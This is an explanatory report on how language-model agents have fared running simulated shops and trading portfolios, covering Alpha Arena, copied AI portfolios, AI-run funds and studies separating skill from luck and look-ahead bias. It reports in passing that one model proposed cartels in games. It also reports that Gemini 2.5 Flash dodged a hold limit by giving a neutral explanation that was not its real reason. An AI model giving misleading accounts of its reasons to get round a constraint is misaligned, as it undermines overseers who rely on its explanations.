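The Arena results are similar. Fable 5 proposed every cartel in its games and finished last. In September, GPT-6 Sol won three of four games in which nobody colluded.

Refusing refunds saved little money. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 refunded its customers $8.54 over six Arena games, while GPT-5.6 Sol refunded $655 and still won. Sol's refunds averaged about $109 a game, or roughly 1.5% of its final balance of $7,400.

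Ordinary business skill matters far more. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports that Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the simulated year. Even Astra made only a quarter of that. The best models find cheap suppliers and keep working steadily all year. In one run, Opus 4.8 paid more than $9,000 for a supplier's "membership", over 80 times what GPT-5.6 Sol spent on refunds in an average game.

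## What have AI-managed portfolios earned?

Language models that traded on their own in public contests have mostly lost money. In both rounds of Alpha Arena, the best-known of these contests, the models together lost close to a third of their starting capital in about two weeks. They lost money even though an AI agent managing investments avoids many of the problems that troubled the AI shopkeepers. It has no customers asking for discounts and no deliveries to track, and it can check its performance at any time.

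Reported results are much better for portfolios in which a model suggests shares and people control the trading. One that used Claude gained 19% in its first five months, while the S&P 500 rose 12%. Some funds sold as AI-run claim even higher returns, but the best-performing ones don't rely on general-purpose chatbots. All of these records are short, and most of the figures come from the companies that offer the portfolios.

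### Six models trade cryptocurrency

The first season of Alpha Arena ran from 18 October to 3 November 2025. Six models received $10,000 each: OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, xAI's Grok 4 and two Chinese models, DeepSeek v3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Max. According to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, all six worked from the same instructions and data, and no person intervened in their trading.

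The models traded on Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange that never closes. They could bet on six coins, including bitcoin and dogecoin, through perpetual futures, contracts that track a coin's price without requiring the trader to own it. Traders can go long, to profit if the price rises, or short, to profit if it falls. These contracts also make it easy to use leverage, or take a position larger than the money put down for it.

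Every two or three minutes, the harness sent each model recent prices, trading volumes, some standard indicators and the state of its account. The model replied with an order or a decision to hold. To open a position, it had to choose the coin, direction, size and leverage, give a short justification and rate its confidence between 0 and 1. It also had to write an exit plan with a price for taking the profit, a price for accepting the loss, and a condition that would void the plan.

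People made no trades, but they shaped the results. Nof1 chose the coins, rewrote the instructions many times before the contest and allowed leverage. It also kept the harness simple, giving the models no news and no way to look up their earlier actions, apart from the details of positions they still held.

One of Claude's trades shows how leverage magnifies gains and losses. On 19 October, when its account was worth $10,259, Claude bought 0.62 bitcoin at about $108,000 each. The position was worth $67,000, but with 20x leverage Claude had to put down only about $3,350. Over almost 16 hours, the harness prompted Claude for a decision 443 times, and Claude held every time. Bitcoin then reached Claude's target of $111,000, and the position closed automatically with a profit of about $1,840 before fees. A rise of less than 3% in bitcoin's price had added 18% to the account. If the price had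 instead fallen about 1.5% to Claude's exit level, Claude would have lost a tenth of the account.

Just before that sale, Claude held positions worth $91,000 in three coins, more than seven times the value of its account. A 5% fall in all three would have cost it over a third of its money, unless its exit orders had closed the positions first.

On 27 October, Qwen and DeepSeek had both more than doubled their money in the contest, and DeepSeek's profit exceeded $13,000 at one point. Then the market reversed, and a week later DeepSeek had less than $500 of that profit left. In *Zero alpha*, Ross (2025) simulated random trading in the same coins and concluded that none of the models had done better than chance.

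There are two lists of final balances. The contest's founder, Jay Azhang, posted one, which ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* reproduces. The other can be calculated from the profits and losses in Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*.

| Model | Azhang's list | Protos' figures |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 | $12,232 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | $10,489 | $10,489 |
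| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | $6,919 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | $4,329 |
| Grok 4 | $4,208 | $5,469 |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | $3,733 |
| **All six** | **$42,298** | **$43,171** |
| **Combined loss** | **29.5%** | **28.0%** |

GPT-5 came last on both lists, losing 59% of its money on one and 63% on the other. The lists agree to within a dollar on the two models that made a profit, Qwen and DeepSeek, and differ by about $400 to $1,300 on each of the other four. This would happen if the figures were taken at slightly different times, after Qwen and DeepSeek had closed their positions but while the other models still held some. ForkLog adds that the contest's own website showed worse results than Azhang's post. Hyperliquid's trading records are public, so anyone willing to go through them could check which figures are right.

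### Why the models lost

All six models lost money on most of their trades. Protos reports that between 25% and 30% of trades made money. At 25%, the average gain has to be three times the average loss to break even.

Fees made it harder to profit. Qwen paid $1,654, the most of any model and more than 40% of what its trading had earned before fees. Gemini paid $1,331 on 238 trades. But most of the losses came from bad bets with borrowed money. Gemini's total loss was more than three times its fees, and Claude lost at least 30% of its money in only 38 trades.

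Fees had been a much bigger problem in trial runs, when the models kept taking profits smaller than the cost of the trade. Nof1 responded by telling them to take fewer, larger positions and write exit plans, and by introducing leverage. The first two changes make sense, but leverage doesn't by itself reduce the burden of fees, because an exchange charges its fee on the whole position. At a leverage of ten, both the gain from a given price rise and the fee are ten times as large relative to the account. Leverage also makes a wrong guess much more expensive.

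The trials also showed that small details of the harness can matter a lot. An early version listed prices from newest to oldest. Although it explained the order, several models read the list as oldest to newest, so rising prices looked like falling ones. When the harness used "free collateral" and "available cash" for the same thing, some models couldn't decide what to do. Both problems were easy to fix once somebody noticed them, but a private investor who sets up a trading agent has to notice them alone, with real money at stake.

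In one trial, the harness didn't let Gemini 2.5 Flash hold its positions more than three times in a row. The model's private reasoning contained complaints about this limit. It then used a command for changing its trading plan, gave a neutral explanation that wasn't its real reason, and went back to holding. The limit was a bad one, since holding is often the right decision, but the inaccurate explanation is a concern for anyone who plans to check an agent's trades by reading its explanations.

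The models' confidence scores were of little use as a warning. Qwen's were routinely the highest and GPT-5's the lowest, and Nof1 saw no connection between the scores and how well the models traded. Qwen did finish the season first and GPT-5 last, but a single run with six models can't establish a pattern.

Azhang said he had deliberately put the models in a difficult position. Language models handle long series of numbers badly, and the harness had given them nothing else. This was a reasonable explanation for a first attempt, and the next contest tested it by adding news.

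### Eight models trade technology shares

Season 1.5 began on 19 November 2025, with US shares replacing cryptocurrency. ForkLog's *New Season of AI Trading Tournament Kicks Off* (2025) reports that Kimi K2 and a secret model joined the original line-up. The secret model turned out to be xAI's Grok 4.20. The organisers gave each of the eight models $10,000 for each of four contests, a total of $320,000.

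- **New Baseline** gave the models market news, a memory and a chance to learn from their own results.
- **Monk Mode** told them to concentrate on preserving their capital.
- **Situational Awareness** let them see their rivals' results and their own rank.
- **Max Leverage** required high leverage in every trade.

Business Standard's May 2026 report describes the same four contests, so its figures are for season 1.5. Only 6 of the 32 accounts made a profit. Together, the accounts lost about a third of their money, roughly $107,000.

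Compulsory leverage can't explain all of the losses. Even if every model had lost everything in Max Leverage, a total of $80,000, the other 24 accounts would still have lost about $27,000 between them, an average of 11% in two weeks. The models now had news and a memory in at least one of the contests, but overall they did no better than in the first season.

Grok 4.20 did best, with its top result in Situational Awareness. 80eight's *AI trading engines keep up their losing streak* (2026), a company blog post, reports that Grok 4.20 was the only model to make a profit. Six accounts made a profit, so this must refer either to a single contest or to each model's average across all four, which the organisers published. If it refers to the average, Grok 4.20 won the season outright, and at least two of the six profitable accounts belonged to models that lost money overall. Gemini 3 Pro would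 also have lost money overall, though it led on the first day with an average profit of more than $500.

FT Alphaville's *Claude, make me rich* argues that these results are to be expected. A language model learns from what investors have written, so it will behave like the average investor, who trades too much and has no information that prices don't already reflect. This explains well why the models had no advantage, but not why they lost so much. Before costs, investors as a group earn the market's return because together they own the market, so a true copy of the average investor would have lost far less. Losing a third of one's money in two weeks normally takes leverage, heavy costs or unusually bad choices.

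The models also made very different decisions when given identical instructions. Azhang told Business Standard that Claude mostly bet on rising prices, Gemini readily bet on falling ones, and Qwen took large risks with leverage. Nof1 had observed the same tendencies in these companies' models before and during the cryptocurrency season, so the tendencies probably come from the models rather than from one market. An operator who replaces one model with another may therefore get a much riskier portfolio without changing the instructions. Doug Clinton, who runs the investment firm Intelligent Alpha, compares managing models to managing human analysts, and finds that results can improve when he tells a model that it is showing a bias.

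In autumn 2025 the organisers announced that they had almost finished designing season two, but they were still preparing it in May 2026. They planned to let the models search the web, reason for longer and take several steps before each decision.

### What it costs to trade too often

Grok 4.20 made 158 trades in Situational Awareness, while Qwen, with the same instructions, made 1,418. Each trade costs the broker's commission plus the spread, which is the small gap between the price a trader can buy at and the lower price they can sell at.

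The table shows the share of a $10,000 account that trading costs would use up if each trade cost 0.05% of the amount traded ($5 on a $10,000 trade) and the models' choices otherwise broke even.

| Size of each trade | Grok 4.20, 158 trades | Qwen, 1,418 trades |
|---|---|---|
| Always $10,000 | 7.9% | 70.9% |
| Everything left in the account | 7.6% | 50.8% |
| A tenth of what is left in the account | 0.8% | 6.8% |

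In the first row, 1,418 trades at $5 each cost $7,090. But an account that has shrunk to $3,000 can make a $10,000 trade only by borrowing. In the second row, there is no borrowing, so the trades shrink along with the account and Qwen loses about half of its money instead of 71%.

A trader in the second row has to earn back its costs every day to break even. Grok 4.20 would need to earn about 0.8% a day before costs, and Qwen about 7%, which no investor can expect to earn for long.

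These assumptions are invented, and the third row gives a much milder result, but they are fairly close to what happened in the cryptocurrency season. Gemini's fees averaged about $5.59 per trade, which is 0.05% of roughly $11,200, a little more than its starting capital.

Frequent trading doesn't always lead to a loss. Qwen paid the highest fees in the first season and still won it. A week before the season ended, it had made the large profit it needed to cover those fees, helped by a favourable market.

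### Eleven contests

Alpha Arena's results are typical of AI trading contests. The blog Flat Circle tracked 11 contests in which models traded or made bets on markets. According to Business Standard, every contest had at least one model that made money, but the median model made money in only two.

The second figure is more informative. A contest with many entrants will usually produce a winner even if none of them has any skill. If eight models each have an independent one in three chance of ending in profit, there is a 96% chance that at least one will. Someone who picks a model before the contest starts is more likely to get something like the median result. Profit is also a low standard, because a model that gained 2% while the market rose 5% would have done better in an index fund.

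Alexander Izydorczyk, formerly head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, wrote that no AI trading program had yet shown a lasting advantage. He expects owners to keep quiet once such programs work, because trading on a good strategy pays better than publicising it. If he is right, AI traders in public contests will always look worse than the best private ones. Jim Moran of Flat Circle thinks the agents in these contests would do better inside a large hedge fund, which has the research and the fast, cheap trading they lack. Both points are plausible, but neither is evidence that a profitable AI trader exists.

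Models have done better at the narrower task of predicting which way earnings estimates will move. Intelligent Alpha, which also runs a fund driven by language models, tests ten models on this task and gives them access to company filings, analysts' forecasts and a few web searches. For the last quarter of 2025, ChatGPT got the direction right 68% of the time, the highest score so far. It's hard to tell how good this is, because Business Standard doesn't give the score for always predicting a rise. A correct prediction also doesn't guarantee a profit, because the share price may already reflect it.

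### The Claude portfolio

The best-known success came from AI Finance Labs, which runs portfolios named after AI models. Its founder is Alejandro Lopez-Lira, a finance professor at the University of Florida. Users of the app Autopilot can copy these portfolios, and the app repeats each trade in their own brokerage accounts. Sikder (2026), in *Retail Investors Put $27 Million Into Claude Trading Portfolio After 19% Gain*, reports that by July nearly 52,000 people had put about $200 million into seven such portfolios. That is an average of about $3,800 per person.

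The Claude portfolio started in March 2026 with $50,000 and the aim of beating the S&P 500. Anthropic had no part in it. By 4 August it had gained 19.04%, against 12.24% for the index, and its followers had invested about $27 million.

The portfolio looked like a failure in June, two months after it started, but like a success by August. BeInCrypto's *Grok Outpaces Claude AI in Stock Trading With 60% Profit* (2026) quotes an earlier post by the operators that put its gain at 2.6%, while the S&P 500 had risen 8.3%. It had bought shares in business software, financial technology and power companies, and missed much of a rally in chip makers. If both sets of figures count from the same day, the portfolio then gained about 16% by 4 August, while the index gained less than 4%. The portfolio gained another 10% in the following month.

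A few days after the 19% result, the portfolio's account on the social network X shut down, along with a similar account for the Grok portfolio. Lopez-Lira gave no reason, and called the project a fun and instructive experiment. Globes, an Israeli business newspaper, notes that such closures usually come from X or from a company that objects to the use of its name. But the portfolio continued on Autopilot, where by 4 September it had gained 31.1% since March and had $49.4 million of followers' money. Sikder gives no figure for the index on that date.

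Reports disagree on whether Claude was in charge. According to BeInCrypto, every decision went through the agent, with no human override. Sikder reports that Claude supplied research and ideas, while Lopez-Lira and his team set the strategy and risk limits and controlled the investment process. Isaac Eidelman, an investment manager at the Israeli insurer Menora Mivtachim, says in Globes that Lopez-Lira explained that he checked Claude's ideas and placed the trades himself.

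Eidelman's account is second-hand, and he picks foreign shares for a living, but what he says fits with Sikder's account. The two versions are partly compatible, because a person could place each trade without ever overruling the model's choice. But a team that sets the strategy and the limits makes some of the most important decisions, so the 19% reflects the work of Lopez-Lira's team as much as Claude's. It can't show what Claude would have earned alone, which is what Alpha Arena was meant to test.

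Most followers didn't earn the published return either. At the portfolio's 10% growth, the $27 million that followers held on 4 August would have reached just under $30 million by 4 September. The total was $49.4 million, so nearly $20 million must have been new money. About 40% of the money in the portfolio had therefore been there for less than a month and had missed the whole 19% gain. Followers also pay fees, and an assumed fee of $100 a year would take 2.6% of the average follower's $3,800, which is more than a third of the Claude portfolio's lead over the index in August.

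### The DeepSeek and Grok portfolios

Among Lopez-Lira's portfolios with available figures, the DeepSeek portfolio has the longest record. It started in February 2025 and had gained 89.1% by September 2026, according to Sikder, who puts its size at about $49.6 million. Globes reports that it gained 74% in the 12 months to early August, while the S&P 500 rose about 20%.

Nearly all of the gain came in the second year. A portfolio that grew by 74% in those 12 months and by 89% in total can't have grown by more than about 9% in its first six months. This is consistent with a few very good months for one type of share, though it doesn't rule out skill in choosing when to buy those shares.

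The figures for the Grok portfolio are less reliable. BeInCrypto gives its gain over nine months as 60% in the headline, 51.6% in the summary and 59% in the text. It also says the S&P 500 rose 36% over the same period, which is hard to reconcile with the rise of about 20% in 12 months that Globes reports. The portfolio probably did beat the index, but these figures are too inconsistent to establish by how much.

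According to BeInCrypto, the Grok portfolio made its money mainly from chip, memory and energy companies that sell to firms building AI data centres. Eidelman suspects that language models prefer technology shares because their training data contains so much about them, and that they rarely suggest a dull chemicals company. If he is right, a portfolio based on a chatbot's suggestions will look well chosen whenever technology shares are rising. Alpha Arena's season 1.5 showed that a model can also lose money on technology shares.

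### Funds sold as AI-run

Investors can also buy funds whose managers advertise that an AI chooses the shares. Globes reports recent results for funds from Bridgewise and TipRanks, which both work with the Israeli fund company Kesem, and from FINQ, whose two funds trade in New York.

| Fund | Period | Return | Index over the same period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridgewise, Israeli shares | 16 months to July 2026 | 105% | 66% (Tel Aviv 125) |
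| Bridgewise, US shares | 16 months to July 2026 | 93% | 33% (S&P 500) |
| FINQ, two funds | February to August 2026 | 23% | about half as much (S&P 500) |
| TipRanks | about two years | 27% | not given |

The funds in the first three rows all beat their index by a wide margin. $10,000 invested in the US Bridgewise fund would have grown to $19,300, compared with $13,300 in the index. The fund holds shares in only 30 of the index's 500 companies, so a few very successful ones could account for most of the difference. The TipRanks fund looks weaker. It earned less in two years than the S&P 500 did in 16 months, which is a fair comparison if the fund holds mainly US shares.

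Globes doesn't state whether these returns are after fees, whether the index figures include dividends, or which currency they are in. The currency could matter a lot for an Israeli fund that buys US shares. If the dollar fell by 10% against the shekel, an index that rose 33% in dollars would have risen only about 20% for an Israeli investor. Comparing the fund's return in dollars with the index's return in shekels would make the fund look better than it was. It is also unclear what the single figure for FINQ's two funds represents, since two different funds rarely earn exactly the same return.

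These funds work differently from the agents in Alpha Arena. FINQ compares shares using data bought from dozens of specialist suppliers. Its founder, Eldad Tamir, says a chatbot recommends different shares each time someone asks. Bridgewise built its own language model for finance, which can't answer questions on unrelated subjects such as cooking. Both companies have a commercial interest in claiming that ordinary chatbots can't do this job, but the losses in Alpha Arena support that claim.

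The funds also differ in how much people decide. Bridgewise's AI picks 30 shares from each index once a quarter, but people had already set the number of shares, the timing and the list to choose from. Trading costs are also much less of a problem with four decisions a year than they were for Qwen. FINQ claims more independence. According to Globes, its funds are the first that the US Securities and Exchange Commission has allowed to run without any human involvement, although people still designed the system and chose the data.

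Hedva Ber, a former Israeli banking supervisor, told Globes that five months of results mean nothing and that judging a portfolio takes at least three to five years, including both rising and falling markets. She is now deputy chief executive of the trading platform eToro, which competes for the same customers, but her standard is sensible. The DeepSeek portfolio can't meet it before February 2028, and the Bridgewise funds, which started in spring 2025, can't until a few months later.

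## Do these returns show skill or luck?

No AI portfolio has a live record long enough to tell skill from luck. A good investor typically needs between 4 and 15 years to show that a lead over the market wasn't luck, and the AI portfolios with published returns are at most about two years old. Researchers have therefore tested language models mainly by replaying past markets and working out how much of each return came from the market as a whole. They found little or no sign that the models can pick shares.

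### How long a record has to be

A portfolio can beat a rising index simply by taking more risk. Beta measures how strongly a portfolio moves with the market. If the S&P 500 gains 12%, a portfolio with a beta of 1.6 will typically gain about 19%, regardless of who picked the shares. The abnormal return, or alpha, is what remains after subtracting the return expected from the portfolio's beta and style. Style is a preference for a type of share, such as large companies or recent winners.

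The Claude portfolio's August results matched these almost exactly. A high beta can't be the whole explanation, because the portfolio lagged far behind a rising index in its first two months. But nobody can attribute the 7-point lead to skill without knowing how much risk produced it.

Alpha can also come from luck. The usual test compares a portfolio's excess return, meaning its return above a benchmark, with how much that excess return fluctuates. The information ratio is the average yearly excess return divided by its volatility (standard deviation). If a portfolio beats its benchmark by an average of 5 percentage points a year, and that excess return has a volatility of 10 points, the ratio is 0.5.

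Good and bad luck partly cancel out over time, so the uncertainty about the average lead shrinks with the square root of the number of years. Dividing the lead by that uncertainty gives the t-statistic:

t = lead ÷ (volatility ÷ √years) = information ratio × √years

By convention, a result is statistically significant once t reaches 1.96. A portfolio with no real advantage would end up that far above or below its benchmark only one time in twenty.

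| Information ratio | t after two weeks | t after five months | Years needed for t = 1.96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 15.4 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3.8 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

A ratio of 0.5 is good for a professional fund manager, and very few sustain a ratio of 1 for long. A two-week contest like Alpha Arena was therefore too short to identify even an exceptional trader, or to show that a model with poor results lacked skill.

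The formula also assumes that the investor's advantage stays the same. AI companies replace their models every few months, so no model will have a 15-year record. A portfolio that keeps switching to the newest model can build a record that long, but its early years will be weak evidence about the model currently managing it.

### Why a contest winner may have no skill

Suppose eight models have no skill, and each has an even chance of ending a contest in profit. The chance that a particular model profits in four independent contests is ½ × ½ × ½ × ½, or 1 in 16. The chance that at least one of the eight does so is 1 − (15/16)⁸, or about 40%. Someone who heard only about that model would hear that it had profited in all four contests.

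Profits were much rarer in the second round of Alpha Arena, where 6 of 32 accounts made money. If every account had that same chance of a profit, there would be only about a 1% chance of any of the eight models profiting in all four contests, so four profits by one model would look like strong evidence of skill.

But this calculation wrongly assumes that the contests were independent. All four covered US technology shares in the same fortnight, so a model that usually bets on rising prices can profit in all four if those shares rise and lose in all four if they fall. In the extreme case, a model's result in one contest determines its results in the other three, and the chance that some model makes a clean sweep is 81%, not 1%. The true figure lies between these.

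The eight models' returns weren't independent of each other either, since the models traded the same shares at the same prices. Holding the four contests in four different months would have given much better evidence.

### When the model already knows what happened

A backtest can cover 20 years of trading in an afternoon, but a language model may have memorized what happened in those years. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna which direction individual US shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. It was right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction.

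This look-ahead bias can greatly inflate returns. In *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, Li, Wang and Ma (2026) developed a way to weaken a model's use of remembered outcomes and tested it on five small models trading the shares of five very large companies. The average backtest return of the most affected model fell by 67.1%.

A backtest can also let an agent trade on news that had not yet been published. Many companies publish their results just after the New York market closes at 16:00, so a backtest that matches headlines to prices by date alone lets an agent trade at the 16:00 price on news from 16:05. Wang used 2026 data to test a simple rule of buying a share after good company news and betting against it after bad news. The rule earned 0.32% per trade with this timing error and lost 0.07% without it.

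Every remedy has drawbacks. Nobody can rerun a live test on next year's model, because each trading day happens only once. Tests on dates after a model's training cover short periods, which limits their statistical power, as Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) point out in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*. Six months of data at an information ratio of 1 gives a t-statistic of only 0.7.

Researchers can also disguise company names and dates. This allows longer tests, but Gao and colleagues warn that it leaves subtler memories intact. For example, a model may still recognize March 2020 when a market loses a third of its value in about a month. Finally, researchers can train a new model only on text from before the test period, but this is expensive.

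JPMorgan's test of AI investing had this problem. NDTV Profit's *JPMorgan Builds AI Agents That Beat 60/40 Model in Backtests* describes eight agents that the bank's strategists built with models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The agents classified the state of the economy by growth and inflation, then moved money between shares and bonds accordingly. In backtests over the past two decades, all eight earned more for the risk they took than the traditional mix of 60% shares and 40% bonds, and the best one beat the mix by 0.7 percentage points a year. Inc. Russia adds that the best agent's largest fall was 19.8%, compared with 37% for the 60/40 portfolio.

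The 20-year record is long, but the lead of 0.7 points a year is small. Reaching a t-statistic of 1.96 over that period takes an information ratio of 0.44, so the lead's volatility would have to be below 1.6 points a year. That would be remarkably steady for a strategy that keeps moving between shares and bonds.

The smaller losses are more impressive but also more suspicious, because a model trained on text about 2008 can use hindsight to decide when to hold bonds. *JPMorgan's AI beat the 60-40 in tests; advisors aren't worried* (Shaw, 2026) reports that the bank's researchers couldn't rule out that the agents had in effect cheated. The strategists warned against trusting "in-sample, overly confident answers of AI", meaning answers about a period the model has already seen. A longer backtest would make luck a less likely explanation, but it wouldn't fix this problem because the model's training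 data would cover the added years too.

### How much came from picking shares?

In *From Knowing to Doing*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) disguised a whole stock market and had ten models trade the shares in the CSI300, an index of 300 large Chinese companies, with 1 million imaginary yuan each. The simulation covered 548 trading days, or about 27 months, from 1 January 2024 to 10 April 2026. Klement (2026), in *AI cannot pick stocks*, mistakenly describes it as a 16-month test. The team came from Tsinghua University and the AI company Stepfun, which made one of the ten models.

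The researchers replaced each company's name with a code and each date with a day number. The models saw prices, trading volumes and figures calculated from them, but no news. To check the disguise, the researchers showed the same data to ten models and asked them to identify the shares and dates. With five guesses at the share and a margin of seven trading days on the date, no model got both right more than 1.5% of the time.

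When Stepfun's model was given real company names, it recommended the distiller Kweichow Moutai partly because it was a "liquor leader", although nothing in the data provided mentioned liquor. When the names were hidden, the model gave only reasons based on prices, such as recent gains and low volatility.

Half of the models beat the index, which gained 36.9%. Zhu and colleagues divided each portfolio's return into three parts. The first is what shares in general earned. The second comes from nine investment styles, such as a preference for recent winners or volatile shares. The third is the remainder, which is the best available estimate of the return from stock picking. The table lists five of the ten models.

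| Model | Total return | From the market | From style | From stock picking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +85.3% | +41.8 | +29.2 | −0.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | +61.3% | +40.0 | +11.8 | −14.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +58.8% | +35.0 | +16.6 | +0.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +8.3% | +38.3 | +23.6 | −38.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | −24.2% | +32.1 | +22.0 | −77.8 |

The three parts don't add up to the total return because the total comes from each model's middle run, while the parts are averages over all its runs.

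Claude was the only one of the ten models to gain anything from stock picking, and it gained 0.2 points in more than two years. Qwen earned the most, but nearly all of its lead over the index came from investment style. Its information ratio of 0.48, the highest of any language model, corresponds to a t-statistic of about 0.7 over this period. Kimi's ratio of −0.77 corresponds to about −1.1, so bad luck could explain even its result. Kimi also traded shares worth about 85 times its portfolio each year, which would cost roughly 8.5% of the portfolio annually at the simulator's fees.

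Conventional machine-learning programs did better as a group. The researchers trained 18 of them on market data up to 2022, and 14 beat the index. The best gained 86.6% and never fell more than 7.4% from a peak, while Qwen fell as much as 24.5%. But Zhu and colleagues published the three-way split of returns only for the language models, so the other programs' returns may also come from investment style.

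Wang reached a similar conclusion about US shares after testing six small and mid-sized models in three periods, which included the crash of 2020, the falling market of 2022 and most of 2026. None of the 91 runs had a significant abnormal return. On average, the agents' trades did no better than randomly chosen shares from the same sector on the same day. In the 2026 period, a simple rule that followed price trends gained 19.0% and an S&P 500 fund gained 12.1%, while no model averaged more than 8.1%.

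Real skill could easily have gone undetected in a single run of Wang's study, because with about a year of data, an agent would have needed an abnormal return of about 14% a year to reach significance. The average over all 91 runs is more informative. It was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%, which makes a large advantage very unlikely for these six models with this harness. Stronger models might do better.

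### What ordinary investors get

*AI Managed Household Portfolios* (Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan, 2026) studies what people would get if they asked a chatbot for shares to buy without a research team's harness, as most do. Every day since August 2025, the researchers have asked versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for recommendations and recorded how the shares performed afterwards, which rules out look-ahead bias.

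The models mostly recommended large technology companies whose shares had already risen. Altiorem's summary of *AI managed household portfolios* gives an average beta of 1.6 and puts 40.9% of the average portfolio in semiconductor companies. ChatGPT 5.0 suggested about 20 holdings, with 18% to 20% of the money in Nvidia, while Gemini's typical portfolio held four or five stocks. According to ThinkAdvisor (2026), companies in the portfolios appeared in nearly ten times as many news articles as the average firm, and media attention was a major influence on the recommendations.

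Over six months, the portfolios beat the S&P 500 by an average of 1.7 percentage points, which was statistically significant. The researchers then compared each share with others of similar size, valuation and recent performance. The lead fell to 0.6 points and was no longer significant. Nearly two-thirds of the original lead had come from the types of share the portfolios held, and an investor could have bought those types cheaply through a fund.

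The study is preliminary and covers less than a year, so it can't rule out a small advantage. The prompts may also explain some of the risk, since they asked for shares that would beat an index, which holding the whole market can't do. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.2's answers to people's financial questions would move them towards diversified funds and larger savings. A household may therefore get sensible advice or a portfolio with a fifth of its money in Nvidia, depending on what it asks.

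### Different runs, same favourites

An investor also needs to know whether an agent will behave consistently, which is separate from whether it has skill. An index fund, for example, has no skill at picking shares, but it does the same thing every day.

Language models are much less consistent. Wang ran the same models repeatedly in the same markets with the same instructions, changing only a random number that set the shares' code names. The returns of two such runs differed by 5.2 points on average. Repeating a run with the same random number, on slightly updated software, changed the return by 5.4 points. The best and worst models of 2026 were only 8.7 points apart, so a ranking based on one run per model would be mostly noise. Two customers who pay for the same agent could also get noticeably different results.

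Irrelevant details can also change the advice. Choukhmane and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 recommended different amounts of stock to men and women. Two-thirds of the gap arose because men and women wrote different prompts. The other third remained when the researchers attached different gender labels to identical prompts.

Agents were more dependable when Wang gave them a simple rule. When told to keep at least 30% in cash if markets looked uncertain or dangerous, GPT-5.6 Luna held less of its portfolio in stocks in all six comparisons, by 30 percentage points on average. The rule made the portfolio less volatile but didn't improve the choice of stocks.

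Each run is somewhat unpredictable, but the models keep choosing similar shares. Carlin and colleagues found the same preference for big technology companies in models from four different firms. If millions of people followed such advice, they might all own the same shares and try to sell them at once. NDTV Profit notes that researchers worry such crowded trades could deepen a market fall. An investor who splits money between two chatbots may not be much safer, because a fall in chip makers would hurt both portfolios.

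*The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management*, by Chen, Sialm and Xu, offers some evidence against this worry. It found that the returns of hedge funds that use AI move together less than those of other hedge funds. But many of these funds are older than today's chatbots, and their professional teams build their own models from their own data. Households that ask the same few chatbots similar questions have much less reason to invest differently from one another. The AI funds also held only about 1.2% to 1.4% of US hedge fund assets from 2022 to 2024, according to a chart in NBER's *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* (2026).

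Crowding is probably not a danger to the market yet. The $200 million in Lopez-Lira's seven copied portfolios is far too little to move the share price of a company like Nvidia, though it could move a small company's if all the followers traded at once.

### The best case for AI investors

Optimists can fairly object that these studies gave general-purpose models little help. Zhu and colleagues gave them no news, and Wang gave them no tools or long-term memory. Better harnesses and training might make a large difference. *AlphaPilot* (2026) describes an agent trained by trial and error to search for useful trading signals. In a simulation with CSI300 shares, it returned 42.9%, while four models that the researchers only prompted returned between −1.7% and 22.8%. Much of that simulated gain may still come from overall market movements and the agent's investment style.

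*Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger lead for a system that combines language models with fixed trading rules. The system's paper-trading account gained 34.5% from March to August 2026, compared with 14.4% for an S&P 500 fund, though its largest fall was also bigger. But the account ran on the system's fallback rules, which don't need a language model, so the result is better evidence for buying recent winners in a rising market than for AI judgement.

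Older forms of AI have a longer record. In a backtest covering 1990 to 2020, researchers from Stanford and Boston College used an "AI analyst" to adjust the portfolios of more than 3,300 mutual funds every three months, and it beat 93% of the human managers (Fortune, 2025). Real funds couldn't all have repeated this, because thousands of them making similar trades would have moved prices. Chen and colleagues found that AI hedge funds outperformed others in their early years, but the advantage later declined, even among the first to adopt the technology.

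Look-ahead bias doesn't explain all of the good results from language models either. *DatedGPT* (2026) compares models trained only on text up to a given date with versions also trained on later text. The later text raised the average return of a news-trading strategy by about a sixth, so most of the return remained without it. But trading costs can erase such returns. Wang had GPT-5.6 Luna rate the tone of headlines and found that the ratings weakly predicted the next day's returns. A strategy that bought the best-rated shares would have had to replace 82% of them every day, and a cost of less than 0.03% per trade would have wiped out the gain.

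Forecasting earnings may be a more promising use of AI. Huang and You (2026) found that mutual funds that adopt AI gather more information about companies' near-term prospects, and that share prices then reflect near-term earnings better. Wang's agents favoured companies that had just announced good results, but most of the price rise was over by the time the agents could trade. An agent that predicts the results before the announcement can trade before that rise.

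Forecasts are also much quicker to test than portfolios, because hundreds of companies report every quarter. In Intelligent Alpha's test, ChatGPT's forecasts were right 68% of the time. Suppose that always predicting a rise would be right 60% of the time. A model with ChatGPT's accuracy, forecasting 500 companies whose results are independent, would then have a t of about 3.7 after a single quarter. Real results aren't independent, since a recession hurts many companies at once, so the test would need more than one quarter. It could still detect forecasting skill years before the portfolio's returns did.

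## What did human overseers do, and did it work?

It takes years to build a record long enough to prove an agent's skill, and until then its operator needs a way to limit the damage it can do. People kept more control in the public experiments than the phrase "fully AI-run" suggests. Their control worked best when a person had to complete every purchase. Monitoring was less reliable, partly because the people watching often let errors continue.

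### Who was in charge of what

| Case | Set the goal | Approved spending | Carried out decisions | Watched and stepped in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
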